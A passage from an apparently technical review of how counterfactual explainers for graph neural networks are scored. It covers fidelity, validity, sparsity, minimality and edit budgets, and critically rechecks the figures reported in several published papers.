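| Tree-Cycles (Prado-Romero and Stilo) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ASD brain networks (Prado-Romero and Stilo) | 0.7722 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
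| BBBP molecules (Prado-Romero and Stilo) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Trees with grids (De Sanctis and colleagues) | 0.9972 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

The Tree-Cycles score is the same for three explainers. One of them, a baseline called DCE, searches the dataset for a graph that the model puts in a different class and returns that graph instead of editing the original. The graphs it returned were about 572 edits away from the originals, which had 307 edges on average. DCE also produced the BBBP score in the table. The model's accuracy alone is enough to predict DCE's fidelity on both datasets.

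When there are more than two classes, an explainer that flips every node can still influence the score, because it can affect how many misclassified nodes move to their true class. But the share of all nodes that do so, r, must be between 0 and 1 − a, so the model's accuracy, a, still keeps the score within narrow limits. If every node flips and the average fidelity is F, the accuracy must be between F and (1 + F)/2. For example, COMBINEX's fidelity of 0.755 on CiteSeer implies that the model classified between 75.5% and 87.8% of the tested nodes correctly.

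### Two ways to average

If some predictions do not flip, the result also depends on whether the average includes them. Failed attempts score 0, so including them multiplies the score by the validity V:

average over all nodes = V × (a − r)

De Sanctis and colleagues appear to include graphs whose predictions the explainer failed to flip when they average fidelity. On their whole-graph version of Tree-Cycles, the model was 100% accurate and CF-GNNExplainer flipped 50.04% of the predictions, for a fidelity of 0.500. Each flip of a correct prediction scores 1, so the average over flipped graphs alone would have been 1.000.

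Prado-Romero and Stilo's experiments also suggest that the fidelity average includes molecules whose predictions did not flip. MACCS, an explainer for molecules, flipped only 40% of the BBBP predictions because of a bug in its original code, and had a fidelity of 0.23. If this were an average over flipped molecules only, the flips from wrong to right would make up about 15% of the dataset, which is more than the 14% that the model had misclassified.

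When failures are included, fidelity largely repeats validity if the model is accurate. De Sanctis and colleagues report that their method, XPlore, had the best validity on 17 of 18 datasets and the best fidelity on the same number, which they take as a sign that its explanations are more faithful. But on Tree-Cycles, where the model made no errors, the two scores are the same. XPlore had a validity of 100% and a fidelity of 1.000, and another explainer, RSGG-CE, had 67.90% and 0.679. The fidelity results are therefore not independent evidence that XPlore's counterfactuals describe the model better.

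With this way of averaging, fidelity can never be higher than validity, so readers can use this rule to check reported scores. A few of the paper's results break it. On the Twitter dataset, XPlore has a fidelity of 0.613 but a validity of 50.71%, and on BA-Shapes, D4Explainer has a fidelity of 0.446 but a validity of 35.16%. These may be misprints, or the two scores may come from different runs.

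### What the AIDS results show

Giorgi and colleagues describe fidelity as a measure of how well counterfactuals align with the model's decisions. Their results on the AIDS dataset, 2,000 molecules that the model classifies as active or inactive against HIV, show that the score is a poor measure of this alignment.

With a GCN, COMBINEX flipped the prediction for every molecule and had a fidelity of 0.517. Random changes to node features also flipped every prediction and had a fidelity of 0.513. But COMBINEX changed about 9% of the features, while the random baseline changed about 52%. Its counterfactuals were also much closer to the average molecule in the dataset, at a distance of 3.7 compared with 24.1 for the baseline.

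Since there are only two classes, both scores imply that the model classified 76% of the tested molecules correctly. The difference of 0.004 cannot come from the quality of the explanations, because the formula gives the same result for every explainer that flips every prediction. It could come from slight differences in the molecules each run included, and it is smaller than the standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.008 that the paper reports.

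An accuracy of 76% would also be poor for this task. De Sanctis and colleagues note that 1,600 of the 2,000 molecules are inactive, so a model that called every molecule inactive would be 80% accurate. A reader who saw only the fidelity scores might blame the explainers for a limit caused by the model.

Random changes to edges had a validity of 0.240 and a fidelity of −0.944 with the Chebyshev network. If failures counted as 0, the fidelity could not be lower than −0.240, so Giorgi and colleagues must have averaged over flipped molecules only. They seem to use a different average from De Sanctis and colleagues, although both papers refer to the same survey. For an explainer that flips half the predictions of a perfectly accurate two-class model, averaging over all predictions would give 0.5, while averaging over only the flipped ones would give 1.

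A score of −0.944 also means that the model had originally misclassified about 97% of the molecules that flipped. Combining the fidelity and validity scores with the accuracy implied by COMBINEX's results gives an estimate of how many molecules flipped in each group:

| Model | Validity of random edge changes | Fidelity | Correctly classified molecules that flipped | Misclassified molecules that flipped |
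|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.458 | −0.033 | 29% | 98% |
| GraphConv network | 0.290 | −0.576 | 8% | 92% |
| Chebyshev network | 0.240 | −0.944 | 1% | 96% |

In all three models, random edge changes apparently flipped almost every wrong prediction. They flipped far fewer of the correct ones, and the number varied between models. The fidelity scores range from −0.033 to −0.944 mainly because of this variation, so they do not show that the random method explained one model more faithfully than another.

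The Chebyshev network's validity on AIDS was 0.240, almost the same as the share of molecules it got wrong (about 24%). As described earlier, the network's reported settings leave it with no way to use edges, so validity should be 0, as it was on CiteSeer. The model's lower certainty about wrong predictions, which might make them easier to flip, is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Either the network differed from its description, or the evaluation counted some molecules as flipped when their predictions had not changed.

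On Proteins, another two-class dataset in the same paper, COMBINEX flipped every prediction of the Chebyshev network but had a fidelity of −0.513. By the same formula, the network would have been right about only 24% of the proteins, much worse than random guessing. A model that bad is possible, but an error in the labels or scoring code seems at least as likely. Reporting the network's accuracy on the tested graphs would have made it easier to tell which was the case.

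## How are edge sparsity and node sparsity measured?

Sparsity scores penalise an explainer for changing most of the graph to flip a prediction. The simplest measure is the number of changes. Many papers divide this number by the size of the graph, but they differ in how they measure size and in whether a higher score is better.

### Counting the edits

Explanation size is the number of edits in the counterfactual. In the five-node example, deleting v–a gives an explanation of size 1, and deleting both v–a and v–b gives one of size 2. Lucic and colleagues count deleted edges, while Villia and colleagues count added edges too.

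A related measure is graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one graph into the other. Prado-Romero and colleagues define it as

graph edit distance = min [ω(p_1) + … + ω(p_n)] over all edit sequences p_1, …, p_n that turn G into G′

where ω(p) is the cost of edit p. If every edit costs 1, this usually equals the explanation size, and Villia and colleagues use both names for the same results.

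The two can differ because graph edit distance normally treats nodes with the same features as interchangeable. Suppose an explainer deletes v–a, v–b and v–c from the five-node graph and connects a, b and c to d instead. The new graph has the same shape as the original but with d at the centre, and since v and d both have feature 0, the graph edit distance is 0. The explainer has made six edits, though, and v's only neighbour is now d, so v's average falls to 0 and its prediction flips. A distance used to explain one node's prediction therefore has to distinguish between nodes even when their features are the same.

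The count also depends on which counterfactual the researchers report, because some explainers produce several for the same input. Villia and colleagues report the number of edits for both the best counterfactual and the first one found. In one test, they use BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which the model decides whether each graph contains a cycle or a house. GCFExplainer, which looks for counterfactuals that work for many graphs at once, averaged 4.3 edits on this dataset for the best counterfactual and 30.09 for the first.

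Undirected edges can cause a further error, because the adjacency matrix records each one twice. Lucic and colleagues halve the difference between the original and counterfactual matrices, so that one deletion counts as 1. But their dataset totals seem to count each edge twice. They list 1,950 edges for Tree-Cycles and 4,100 for BA-Shapes, while Villia and colleagues list 971 and 2,055. Dividing the number of deleted edges by a total that counts every edge twice would halve the score.

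The average subgraph sizes that Lucic and colleagues report do not seem to have this problem. Their Tree-Cycles subgraphs average 19.12 nodes, and connected graphs of that average size must average at least 18.12 edges. The reported average is 18.99 edges, and half of that would be too few.

### Share changed or share kept

Two deletions may be a tiny part of a large neighbourhood or half of a small one. To show the difference, edge sparsity compares the number of edits with the number of edges:

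share of edges changed = (edges deleted + edges added) / (edges in the original graph)

share of edges kept = 1 − share of edges changed

Papers use "sparsity" for both definitions, although a good score is near 0 for the first and near 1 for the second. The table shows each definition's score for deleting v–a if the denominator includes only the four edges.

| Source | Definition | Deleting v–a | Better |
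|---|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues | share kept | 0.75 | higher |
| Prado-Romero and Stilo | 1 − distance / size of the graph | 0.75 | higher |
| Prado-Romero and colleagues | distance / size of the graph | 0.25 | lower |
| Giorgi and colleagues | share modified | 0.25 | lower |

Descriptions of sparsity do not always match the formulas. Lucic and colleagues describe it as the proportion of edges removed, but add that 0 means every edge was removed and that values near 1 are best. Only the proportion of edges kept fits that scale. It also fits their results, since CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.90 on Tree-Cycles after deleting about 2 edges from subgraphs of about 19. Conversely, Prado-Romero and colleagues say that sparsity measures similarity, but their formula gives a higher score to less similar graphs.

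A sparser explanation ordinarily means one with fewer edits. Some papers instead measure sparsity as the share of edges or nodes changed, so a higher value means more edits and their wording can seem reversed. For example, Giorgi and colleagues list "increased sparsity" as a weakness of competing methods, and De Sanctis and colleagues list "greater sparsity" as a drawback of making edge additions more likely.

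Sparsity scores can differ widely between similar baselines. The 1HOP baseline of Lucic and colleagues keeps only the edges in the target node's immediate neighbourhood, and its sparsity on BA-Shapes is 0.05. Giorgi and colleagues test a baseline that keeps only a subgraph around the target, and its sparsity on CiteSeer is 0.937. Both baselines removed about 94–95% of the edges, but the first score is the share of edges kept and the second is the share removed.

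The sparsity scores that Prado-Romero and Stilo report seem inconsistent with their formula. On their whole-graph version of Tree-Cycles, three explainers had average edit distances of 570.04, 571.88 and 581.20, and sparsity scores of 0.63, 0.63 and 0.64. If the scores measured the share of the graph kept, the explainer with the largest distance should normally have the lowest score, but it has the highest.

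All three scores instead match the distance divided by 907. Each graph has 300 nodes and about 307 edges, so 907 could be the total of nodes, edges and one feature per node. If so, a score of 0.63 means that the counterfactual changed 63% of the graph, whereas under the formula it would mean that 63% was kept.

From here on, edge sparsity means the share of edges changed, so lower values mean fewer changes. On this scale, CF-GNNExplainer's scores of 0.90 on Tree-Cycles and 0.99 on BA-Shapes become 0.10 and 0.01.

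### How the denominator changes the score

The same edit can have very different scores depending on how many edges the denominator includes. Here are the scores for a single deleted edge:

| Edges in the denominator | Share changed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (five-node example) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 19 (average Tree-Cycles subgraph) | 0.053 | 0.947 |
| 971 (whole Tree-Cycles graph) | 0.0010 | 0.9990 |
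| 1,106 (average BA-Shapes subgraph) | 0.0009 | 0.9991 |

Deleting 58 edges from the average BA-Shapes subgraph gives the same sparsity score as deleting one from the average Tree-Cycles subgraph. CF-GNNExplainer therefore has a better sparsity score on BA-Shapes, even though it deleted slightly more edges there (2.39 on average, compared with 2.09 on Tree-Cycles). On Tree-Cycles, dividing by the number of edges in the whole graph instead of the computation subgraph would make the score about 50 times smaller without changing the explanation.

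For a single target node, the denominator is the same for every explainer, so it cannot affect their ranking. It can affect the ranking when researchers average over several nodes. Suppose two target nodes have subgraphs with 10 and 100 edges. One explainer deletes 1 edge for the first node and 5 for the second, and another deletes 2 for each. The second explainer deletes fewer edges on average (2 rather than 3), but its average edge sparsity is worse (0.11 rather than 0.075).

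Lucic and colleagues' results on BA-Shapes include a similar reversal. They tested GNNExplainer by deleting only its top-ranked edge, which gave an edge sparsity of 0.06. CF-GNNExplainer deleted more than twice as many edges, yet its edge sparsity was 0.01. One deletion can average 6% of the edges only if many of the subgraphs are small, so the two averages probably cover different nodes. GNNExplainer's deletion flipped only 10% of the predictions, while CF-GNNExplainer flipped 61%.

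Two other baselines in the same study deleted almost the same average number of edges on BA-Shapes, 503 for the random baseline and 504 for 1HOP, but their edge sparsity was 0.42 and 0.95. Dividing the average number of deletions by the average share deleted gives about 1,200 edges per subgraph for the random baseline and about 530 for 1HOP. This gap also probably comes from averaging over different nodes, because the random baseline flipped every prediction and 1HOP flipped 40%.

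### When the explainer can add edges

Edge sparsity cannot exceed 1 if an explainer only deletes edges, but it can if the explainer adds them, because the denominator includes only the original edges. The five-node graph has four edges and six unconnected pairs of nodes, so connecting all six pairs gives an edge sparsity of 6/4 = 1.5.

The share kept would then be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even though every original edge remains. The name is also misleading for smaller changes, since adding one edge to the five-node graph gives a "share kept" of 0.75 although the explainer kept all four original edges.

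Real explainers make this many edits. In the tests by Villia and colleagues, D4Explainer averaged 36.72 edits on BA-2Motifs, whose graphs average 25.49 edges, a ratio of about 1.44. The edit distances in Prado-Romero and Stilo's Tree-Cycles results are about 1.9 times the number of edges, but the larger denominator they seem to have used brings the score down to 0.63.

Dividing by the number of edges that appear in either graph would keep the score at or below 1. Connecting all six pairs in the five-node example would then score 6/10 = 0.6. Dividing by the number of possible node pairs would also work, but it would make most scores too small to be useful. The average BA-Shapes subgraph has 304 nodes and therefore 46,056 pairs, so one edit would score about 0.00002.

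Additions can also bring new nodes and edges into the target's computation subgraph. A paper that divides by the size of this subgraph therefore has to specify whether it measures the size before or after the edits.

### Changes to node features

Node sparsity could refer to at least three quantities:

- **Share of nodes touched:** the number of nodes with at least one changed feature, divided by the number of nodes.
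- **Share of feature entries changed:** the number of changed entries in the feature matrix X, divided by the total number of entries.
- **Magnitude of change:** how far the feature values moved, for example the sum of the absolute differences between X and X′.

In the five-node example, lowering node a's feature from 1 to 0.7 reduces the average to s = 2.7/5 = 0.54. The probability of class 1 falls to 0.475 and the prediction flips, although no edge has changed. The edit changes one of the five nodes and one of the five feature entries, so both shares are 0.2. The magnitude of the change is 0.3.

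The two shares are equal only because each node has a single feature. If every node had 99 more features that the model did not use, the same edit would still change 20% of the nodes but only 0.2% of the feature entries (1 in 500). The magnitude would still be 0.3. Below, node sparsity means the share of feature entries changed.

An explainer can also flip the prediction by making a smaller change to each of several nodes:

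| Edit | s | Share of entries changed | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 1 to 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| a, b and c from 1 to 0.9 each | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Both edits produce the same prediction. The first changes fewer entries, the second has a smaller sum of squares, and the sum of absolute changes is the same for both. COMBINEX uses mean squared error to limit changes to continuous features, so spreading a change over more entries can reduce this part of its loss while making its node sparsity worse. A search that adjusts features smoothly may also change many entries by tiny amounts, so the share of entries changed can depend on how large a difference the researchers count as a change.

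Giorgi and colleagues describe node sparsity as the ratio of modified features, without giving a formula. Their results fit a share of entries in the feature matrix, not a share of nodes as the name suggests. On CiteSeer, their baseline that changes features at random has a node sparsity of 0.489. Each node has 3,703 features, so randomly changing about half of all entries would alter practically every node, and a score that counted nodes would be close to 1.

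When nodes have many features, a small ratio can mean many changes. COMBINEX has a node sparsity of 0.031 on CiteSeer. If the score counts entries, that is about 115 changed entries per node (0.031 × 3,703 features). Each entry records whether a paper contains a particular word, so the counterfactual would add or remove about 115 words per paper. In a computation subgraph with ten papers, that would be about 1,150 changes.

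COMBINEX's score on the AIDS molecules is higher, at 0.087, but it represents far fewer changed entries. These molecules have about 16 atoms on average, with four features each, so 0.087 is about five or six changed entries per molecule. Reporting the number of changed entries as well as the ratio would make this difference clear.

Edge sparsity counts only edits to edges, and node sparsity counts only edits to node features. Lowering a's feature therefore has an edge sparsity of 0, and deleting v–a has a node sparsity of 0. Giorgi and colleagues give no score when an explainer cannot make the relevant kind of edit, so a method that only edits edges does not get a perfect node sparsity score for leaving the features alone.

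Combining both kinds of edit in a single number requires a choice of units. De Sanctis and colleagues add the size of the change in the adjacency matrix to the size of the change in the feature matrix:

distance = ‖A − A′‖ + ‖X − X′‖

If both terms are sums of absolute differences, deleting the edge v–a adds 2, because the adjacency matrix records the edge twice, while lowering a's feature adds only 0.3, so the feature edit counts as a much smaller change. If the features ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, and the model's weights were adjusted to match, the same feature edit would add 30 and count as a larger change than the deletion.

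### Minimality

A counterfactual can have few edits and still include unnecessary ones. Calling it minimal can mean that no smaller subset of its edits flips the prediction, so none of them is redundant. It can also mean that no permitted set with fewer edits flips the prediction, even a set of completely different edits.

Having no redundant part is necessary for a set of edits to be the smallest possible, but not sufficient. Suppose the five-node graph also contained two separate nodes, e and f, each with feature 0.4. Connecting v to one of them gives s = 3.4/6 = 0.567, and the prediction stays at class 1. Connecting v to both gives s = 3.8/7 = 0.543 and flips the prediction. This counterfactual needs both additions, but deleting v–a alone would also flip the prediction.

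Prado-Romero and colleagues use the heading "minimality evaluation" for measures of distance or similarity, including explanation size and graph edit distance. These show how close the counterfactual is to the original graph, but not whether it needs every edit. Villia and colleagues measure redundancy more directly:

minimality = (subsets of the edits that leave the prediction unchanged) / (all subsets of the edits)

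The result depends on whether "all subsets" includes the complete set of edits, which always flips the prediction if the counterfactual is valid.

| Edits | Including the complete set | Excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| delete v–a | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |
| delete v–a and v–b | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| add v–e and v–f | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1 |

Under both versions, deleting v–a and v–b scores badly because either deletion would have been enough. But if the complete set is included, adding two edges scores higher than deleting one, even though the single deletion is the smallest possible counterfactual. In general, a set of k edits with no redundant part scores 1 − 1/2^k, so larger sets can score higher. Excluding the complete set fixes this, because every such set then scores 1.

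Villia and colleagues may have used both versions. Their random baseline for whole graphs scores 1, which is possible only if the complete set is excluded. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer's counterfactuals delete one edge each, and its score of 0.500 is what the other version would give.

They also describe a minimal counterfactual as the smallest set of edits that flips the prediction, but their score does not test whether a smaller set would work. Their random baseline tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions, and on BA-2Motifs it flipped every graph's prediction with a single edit. RSGG-CE, a generative explainer, averaged 8.53 edits on the same dataset, yet it had a higher minimality score than CF², which averaged 5.06.

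Both properties take a lot of computation to check for large sets of edits. A set of 35 edits, about the average for D4Explainer on BA-Shapes, has about 34 billion subsets. To show that a counterfactual is the smallest possible, a researcher also has to rule out smaller sets made of other edits. For a counterfactual with three deletions, this means testing each deletion alone and every pair. That takes 190 runs of the model on a subgraph with 19 edges, but 612,171 runs on one with 1,106.

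## Why does allowing fewer edits leave more nodes without a counterfactual?

Some predictions flip after a single edit, while others need many. The flip cost of a node is the smallest number of permitted edits that flips its prediction, or infinity if no permitted edits do. With an edit budget of k, the limit on validity described earlier becomes

validity at budget k ≤ (number of nodes with flip cost k or less) / (number of nodes tested)

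Lowering k can remove nodes from the count on the right but never add any. This holds for every explainer, because the smallest number of edits that flips a node's prediction depends on the model, the node and the permitted edits, not on how the explainer searches.

Suppose nine of ten target nodes need at least 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8 edits to change their predictions, and no set of edits changes the prediction for the tenth. The table shows the results for a perfect explainer, which finds the smallest counterfactual whenever it is within the edit limit.

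| Edit budget | Nodes flipped | Validity | Total edits | Mean explanation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 11 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.8 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.9 | 24 | 2.67 |

Reducing the number of edits allowed from 8 to 1 lowers validity from 0.9 to 0.4, and a better algorithm could not prevent this. Validity never reaches 1, however many edits are allowed, because one node has no counterfactual.

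This pattern applies when the budget sets a maximum number of edits. If an explainer must make exactly k edits, validity can fall as k rises, because an extra edit can change the prediction back. When Lucic and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles by deleting a fixed number of its top-ranked edges, deleting three edges flipped 44% of the predictions, but deleting four flipped 42%.

### Averages over different nodes

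The mean explanation size in the table rises with the budget because each increase brings in nodes that need more edits, even though the explainer never uses more edits than a node needs. Zhang et al. and Villia et al. both average size over successful counterfactuals only, since a node without a counterfactual has no explanation size. This is reasonable, but it makes mean size alone insufficient for ranking two explainers that flip different nodes.

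Suppose a wasteful explainer flips only the four easiest nodes in the example and uses two edits for each. Its mean size of 2 looks better than the perfect explainer's 2.67 at a budget of 8, even though the perfect explainer flips those same four nodes with one edit each.

Villia and colleagues' results on Cora have the same problem. CF² averaged 1.20 edits and CF-GNNExplainer averaged 2.73, but CF² flipped only 4.2% of the nodes, while CF-GNNExplainer flipped all of them. CF-GNNExplainer could also have averaged 1.20 edits on the nodes that CF² flipped and still averaged 2.73 overall, if the other nodes took about 2.80. So the averages don't show that CF² finds smaller counterfactuals for the same node.

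Verma and colleagues call CF-GNNExplainer's small explanation size "deceptive" for this reason. In their tests on Tree-Cycles, it deleted only 1.05 edges on average but failed on 49% of the nodes. A deletion-only version of their own explainer, InduCE, flipped the prediction for every node with an average of 1.40 deletions. If InduCE also averaged 1.05 deletions on the nodes that both methods flipped, it averaged about 1.76 on the rest.

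A large average can also overstate how many edits are necessary. On the BBBP molecules, GCFExplainer flipped every prediction with 16.82 edits on average. Villia and colleagues suggest that predictions on their real-world datasets need more extensive changes, but their random baseline, which makes at most four edits, flipped 65% of the BBBP predictions with 1.57 edits on average. At least 65% of these predictions can therefore be flipped with four or fewer edits.

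Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting validity at several budgets and comparing explanation sizes only on nodes that both explainers flipped. They could also report the median size over all tested nodes, counting each failure as infinite. In the ten-node example, the median is 2 for the perfect explainer at a budget of 8 and infinite for the wasteful one.

### Why explainers miss flips that exist

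Real explainers usually fall short of the limit because the smallest counterfactual is hard to find. Verma and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The graph has one node for each set and one for each item, and each set is connected to its items. The model puts the target node v in class 1 if every item belongs to a set connected to v, and the explainer may only add edges between v and sets. The smallest counterfactual therefore connects v to the sets in a smallest cover. For example, if the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, v has to connect to {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the smallest counterfactual adds two edges.

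The theorem concerns the worst case, and a single edit changes the model's prediction for many real nodes. But the theorem explains why explainers rely on approximate searches, which can miss a small counterfactual or fail to find any.

### How CF-GNNExplainer searches

CF-GNNExplainer, the deletion-only method of Lucic and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Give every edge in the target's computation subgraph a score of 1. In an undirected graph, both directions of an edge share one score.
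2. Pass each score through a sigmoid. Keep the edge if the result is at least 0.5 and delete it otherwise. Since sigmoid(0) = 0.5, the explainer deletes an edge once its score drops below 0.
3. Run the original model on the resulting graph. If the prediction flips, save the graph unless an earlier counterfactual had fewer deletions.
4. Compute the loss, L_pred + β × (number of deleted edges), and adjust the edge scores to reduce it.
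5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations, then return the saved graph, if there is one.

L_pred is the logarithm of the model's probability for the original class until the prediction flips, and 0 afterwards. After a flip, only the distance penalty remains, and it raises the scores of deleted edges until some of them return. The prediction may then flip back. The search can cross between the two classes repeatedly, and each crossing may produce a smaller counterfactual.

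(The published pseudocode adds the gradient of the loss to the scores, which would increase the loss. This is presumably a sign error, because the text says that the method minimises the loss.)

### How β can hide a flip

The five-node example shows how the distance penalty can stop this kind of search from finding a counterfactual. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change in an edge's score usually doesn't change its rounded value. De Sanctis et al. and Zhang et al. therefore round the values when they run the model but ignore the rounding when they calculate gradients. The calculation below does the same.

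On the original graph, the model's probability for class 1 is p = 0.622 and the average feature is s = 0.6. The effect of the edge v–a on log p is

rate of change of log p with the weight of v–a = 10 × (1 − p) × (1 − s) / 5 = 10 × 0.378 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.302

Reducing the weight of edge v–a lowers log p at a rate of 0.302 but raises the distance penalty at rate β, so the edge's score falls only if β is less than 0.302.

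With β = 0.5, the value Lucic and colleagues chose, the scores of v–a, v–b and v–c all rise. The score of v–d also rises, because deleting that edge would make the model more confident. The explainer keeps all four edges at every step and returns no counterfactual, although deleting one edge would flip the prediction.

With β = 0.1, the first three scores fall. The edges v–a, v–b and v–c affect the model equally, so their scores stay equal and drop below 0 together, after about 215 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The explainer deletes all three edges, which lowers s to 0 and flips the prediction. When the penalty restores the edges, they also return together. The search never tests deleting just one edge, so it returns a counterfactual of size 3 even though one deletion would be enough. With an edit budget of 2, this would count as a failure.

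Edges in real graphs are rarely this similar, and slightly different starting scores would separate them. De Sanctis and colleagues add a little random noise at the start of their search to create such differences.

Lucic and colleagues also tried β = 0.1 but chose 0.5, which suggests that a smaller penalty won't always lead to more flips in practice. But they tuned β together with the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of steps, so this choice does not isolate the effect of β.

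### Penalties and budgets

A penalty can act as a budget under ideal conditions. If each flip reduced the loss by a fixed amount R and each edit added β, a perfect search would flip every node that needed fewer than R/β edits. With R = 1 and β = 0.3, it would flip nodes that needed up to 3 edits.

The effect of the penalty in CF-GNNExplainer's loss depends on the model's confidence, and the loss does not give a fixed reward for a flip. Suppose the five-node model used sigmoid(100(s − 0.55)) instead of sigmoid(10(s − 0.55)). Every graph's predicted class would stay the same, so flipping a prediction would take as many edits as before. But the model's probability for class 1 on the original graph would be 0.993, and the rate calculated above would fall to about 0.054. The search would then fail even with β = 0.1.

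A fixed budget of one edit would allow the same counterfactuals for both models. Validity is therefore easier to interpret at a stated budget than at a stated β, although an explainer with a budget can still miss edits that flip the prediction.

### The original CF-GNNExplainer results

In the original experiment, validity and explanation size rose together across three methods that only delete edges. These are their results on BA-Shapes:

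| Method | Predictions flipped | Mean deletions |
|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 61% | 2.39 |
| Delete every edge in the target's immediate neighbourhood | 79% | 10.56 |
| Delete random sets of edges and keep the smallest that works | 100% | 503.31 |

The random baseline's success means that CF-GNNExplainer's failures came from its search, but the table does not show how many deletions the missed nodes needed.

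The figure of 503 mostly reflects how the baseline works. Each attempt deletes about half of the edges, or 553 in an average subgraph of 1,106 edges. The standard deviation across attempts is about 17, so the smallest of 500 attempts should delete roughly 503. In a subgraph this large, random sampling would almost never test a set of two or three deletions.

Verma and colleagues later showed that many of the missed counterfactuals can be small. On BA-Shapes, they tested only nodes in the houses. CF-GNNExplainer flipped 63% of these nodes with an average of 1.31 deletions, while the deletion-only version of InduCE flipped 93.4% with an average of 1.42. CF-GNNExplainer therefore missed counterfactuals for nearly a third of the nodes, and finding them barely increased the average size.

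### How ATEX-CF uses its budget

ATEX-CF, the method of Zhang and colleagues that both adds and deletes edges, combines a penalty with a fixed budget. Its loss has three parts:

L = 1.5 L_pred + 0.5 L_dist + 0.5 L_plau

L_pred works as in CF-GNNExplainer, and L_dist is the number of added and deleted edges. L_plau penalises unusual changes to the graph's structure, such as a large jump in a node's degree.

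The explainer first lists candidate edits. The deletions come from the area around the target node, and the additions come from GOttack, an algorithm designed to make graph networks misclassify nodes. GOttack looks for nodes where adding an edge between them and the target is likely to change the target's prediction.

ATEX-CF gives each candidate edit a value between −1 and 1, starting at 0. A value above 0.5 adds the edge and one below −0.5 deletes it. If more candidates pass these thresholds than the budget κ allows, ATEX-CF applies only the κ with the largest absolute values. It then runs the model and updates the values to reduce the loss. The search can stop early once the prediction has flipped and the number of edits has stopped changing.

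Finally, ATEX-CF prunes the result by trying to undo each edit, starting with the one that seems least important. If the prediction stays flipped without an edit, the explainer drops that edit. In the five-node example, pruning would shorten the counterfactual that deletes v–a, v–b and v–c. Restoring v–a gives s = 1/3 and restoring v–b as well gives s = 0.5, so the prediction stays flipped. Restoring v–c too would reverse the flip, so the final explanation deletes only v–c.

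Pruning reduces explanation size without lowering validity because it undoes only edits that aren't needed to flip the prediction. On Cora, it reduced the average explanation size from 1.71 edits to 1.62, while validity stayed at 0.71.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the L_dist penalty from the loss, validity changed only from 0.71 to 0.70 and the average size from 1.62 to 1.66, so the penalty made little difference once the explainer had a budget and a pruning step. But a budget alone does not keep explanations small. In the same study, GOttack and another attack method, Nettack, always used all five permitted edits, and each flipped 53% of the nodes on Cora.

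### What a larger budget adds

On Cora, ATEX-CF's validity rose from 0.46 with a budget of one edit to 0.76 with a budget of 15. A single addition or deletion was therefore enough to flip the prediction for at least 46% of the nodes.

With a budget of 5, validity was 0.72 and the average size was 1.63. If the nodes that had flipped with one edit still used one, the newly flipped nodes needed about 2.7 edits each:

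(0.72 × 1.63 − 0.46 × 1) / (0.72 − 0.46) ≈ 2.7

The overall average rises only slightly because most of the flipped nodes are easy ones.

Small differences between budgets are less reliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, validity on Cora is 0.70 with a budget of 20, compared with the 0.76 reported for a budget of 15. A perfect explainer could not do worse with a larger budget on the same nodes and model, so either the experiments differed in some other way or the search missed flips it had found before.

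ATEX-CF missed some counterfactuals on Tree-Cycles. It flipped 58% of the nodes, while C2Explainer, which can also add edges, flipped 74% with the same budget of five edits. C2Explainer used more edits on average (3.09, compared with 1.29 for ATEX-CF), but part of that difference could come from the harder nodes it flipped.

### Making additions expensive

Some edits are less realistic than others. A published paper cannot easily gain a new citation to another paper, for example. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a budget in which an addition could cost more than a deletion:

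C × (number of additions) + (number of deletions) ≤ κ

The table adds intermediate costs to the results given earlier for Cora, with κ = 20.

| Cost of an addition (C) | Edits within the budget | Validity | Mean additions | Mean deletions | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any 20 edits | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.78 |
| 10 | two additions, or one with up to 10 deletions | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
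| 15 | one addition with up to 5 deletions | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| 20 | one addition alone, or up to 20 deletions | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| 21 | deletions only | 0.42 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

(The second column leaves out the option of using only deletions where additions are also possible.)

Validity hardly changes until a single addition uses the whole budget. It then falls from 0.69 to 0.54, probably because many nodes needed both an addition and a deletion. It falls again to 0.42 when an addition exceeds the budget and so becomes impossible. Budgets of 5 and 10 give similar results, with validity at 0.53 or 0.54 when one addition uses the whole budget and 0.43 or 0.42 when it exceeds the budget.

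The average size first falls to 1.42 and then returns to 1.78, even though each step tightens the budget. When C is 20, every counterfactual uses either one addition or only deletions, so an average of 0.49 additions means that 49% of the successful counterfactuals add a single edge. The other 51% must average 0.93/0.51 ≈ 1.82 deletions. Once additions are impossible, the single-addition counterfactuals disappear and the average returns to about the level of the deletion-only ones.

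### When more kinds of edit improve both scores

Lowering the limit on the number of edits forces a trade-off between validity and size, but allowing more kinds of edit can improve both. Every earlier counterfactual remains available, so no node needs more edits than before to change its prediction.

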